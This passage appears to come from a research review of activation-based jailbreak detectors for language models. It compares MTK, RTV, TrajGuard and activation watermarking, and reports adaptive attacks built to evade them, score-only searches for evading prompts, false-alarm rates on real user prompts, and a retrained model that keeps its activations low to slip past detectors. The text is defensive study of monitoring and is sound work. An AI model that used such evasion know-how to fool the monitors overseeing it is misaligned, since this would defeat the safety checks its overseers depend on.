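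Some results suggest that the searches failed rather than that evasion is impossible. When the attacker put more weight on imitating the nearest benign reference, the jailbreak rate fell to almost zero, yet MTK still caught every attempt. If the attacker can't evade the detector even after giving up the jailbreak, either the substitute is a poor guide to the ranks or the optimizer is failing.

The first attack gives more reason to think that the two goals compete. When it put the most weight on imitation, MTK's recall fell to 29%, so the ranks did not make evasion impossible, but the jailbreak rate also fell to 21%. Evasion improved as the jailbreak rate dropped, though a better search might find a better compromise.

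An attacker can search for an evading prompt without gradients. Bailey and colleagues' gray-box attack partly evaded every probe using only scores, and MTK also produces a score. The lack of a gradient helps a defender by making the search slower and less direct, but an evading prompt may still exist. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might keep a jailbreak's activations close to benign ones in every layer.

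Repeating the adaptive tests would take some work, because the instructions in the project's code repository, Rookie143's *MTK*, include steps for running the detector on stored prompts but nothing about the adaptive attacks.

### False alarms from real users

Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK's released code on its four models and reproduced its scores. They then set the threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and applied it to real users' prompts from ToxicChat. MTK flagged 12% of those prompts on Llama 3, 24% on Llama 2, 25% on Vicuna and 27% on Mistral.

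At this threshold, MTK caught 97% of attacks on Llama 2, averaged over 12 types, but it would also raise false alarms on almost a quarter of real prompts. The problem isn't specific to merged detectors, since a linear probe trained on the same references did little better on Llama 2, flagging 20% of the ToxicChat prompts. Zhang and colleagues also took benign prompts from Dolly when they compared detectors under adaptive attack, so the false alarm rate that goes with the recalls of 76% and 85% may be much higher in practice than the nominal 5%. RTV could have the same problem, because its harmless prompts came from Alpaca, another curated set.

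Recalibrating on real prompts brings false alarms back to an acceptable rate, but Tehabsim and colleagues found that it reveals large gaps in detection for some types of attack. Some combinations had low recall despite a high AUROC. Changing the references to catch more of one type of attack could also make MTK miss more of another.

They also noticed that the released Mistral version compares a new prompt's activations with reference activations from a neighbouring layer. Yet MTK had its highest average AUROC on Mistral in the original paper. Neighbouring layers often have similar activations, so the mismatch may do little harm. But if the published results came from the same code, MTK's success there didn't depend on comparing activations at matching layers.

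The re-evaluation used stored attack prompts, so it doesn't test MTK against new adaptive attacks. Its manual check also found that labels from HarmBench and from StrongREJECT, the grader Bailey and colleagues used, did not reliably show whether an answer was harmful in practice, so attack success rates based on these labels may be inaccurate.

Reading every layer also may not add information about harm from each one. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested two probes at different depths. The earlier one distinguished harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of only 64%, but separated two harmless datasets with 87%, so it mostly detected topic. The deeper one did detect harm, blocking 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts. Under adaptive attack, it blocked none of 300 prompts, and even the highest score was well below the threshold. A merged detector might catch attacks that push scores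 this far down if such low scores are rare in benign traffic.

### Watching the answer or keeping a secret

RTV and MTK read only the prompt, but in Bailey and colleagues' suffix experiments, probes that read the answer were the hardest to evade. *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks the Mahalanobis distance between the model's activations and a benign reference as the model generates its answer. It can therefore, in principle, detect an ordinary-looking prompt that leads to an unusual answer. An attacker would have to keep the distance low throughout the harmful part of the answer. That may be harder than passing a single check on the prompt, but the backdoor experiments showed that a retrained model can do it against some detectors.

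Another approach makes the detector harder to copy. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) fine-tune the model so that its activations align with a secret, randomly chosen direction when it gives a harmful answer. The monitor then measures this alignment. An attacker who knows the method but not the direction can only practise against a monitor that uses a different direction.

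At a 1% false positive rate, attacks developed on such stand-ins evaded each of three ordinary monitors at least 79% of the time. These were an activation probe trained on the same data and two language models that classify text. The secret direction cut the evasion rate by more than half, but ordinary jailbreaks not designed to evade the monitor still did so between 34% and 68% of the time, depending on the type.

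Aremu and colleagues assume that the attacker can query the deployed model but cannot see its fine-tuned weights or the monitor's scores. Someone with the weights could probably estimate the direction by comparing activations from harmful and benign answers, as a defender does to build a mean-difference probe. The method therefore suits remotely served models, whereas RTV was tested against an attacker with full access.
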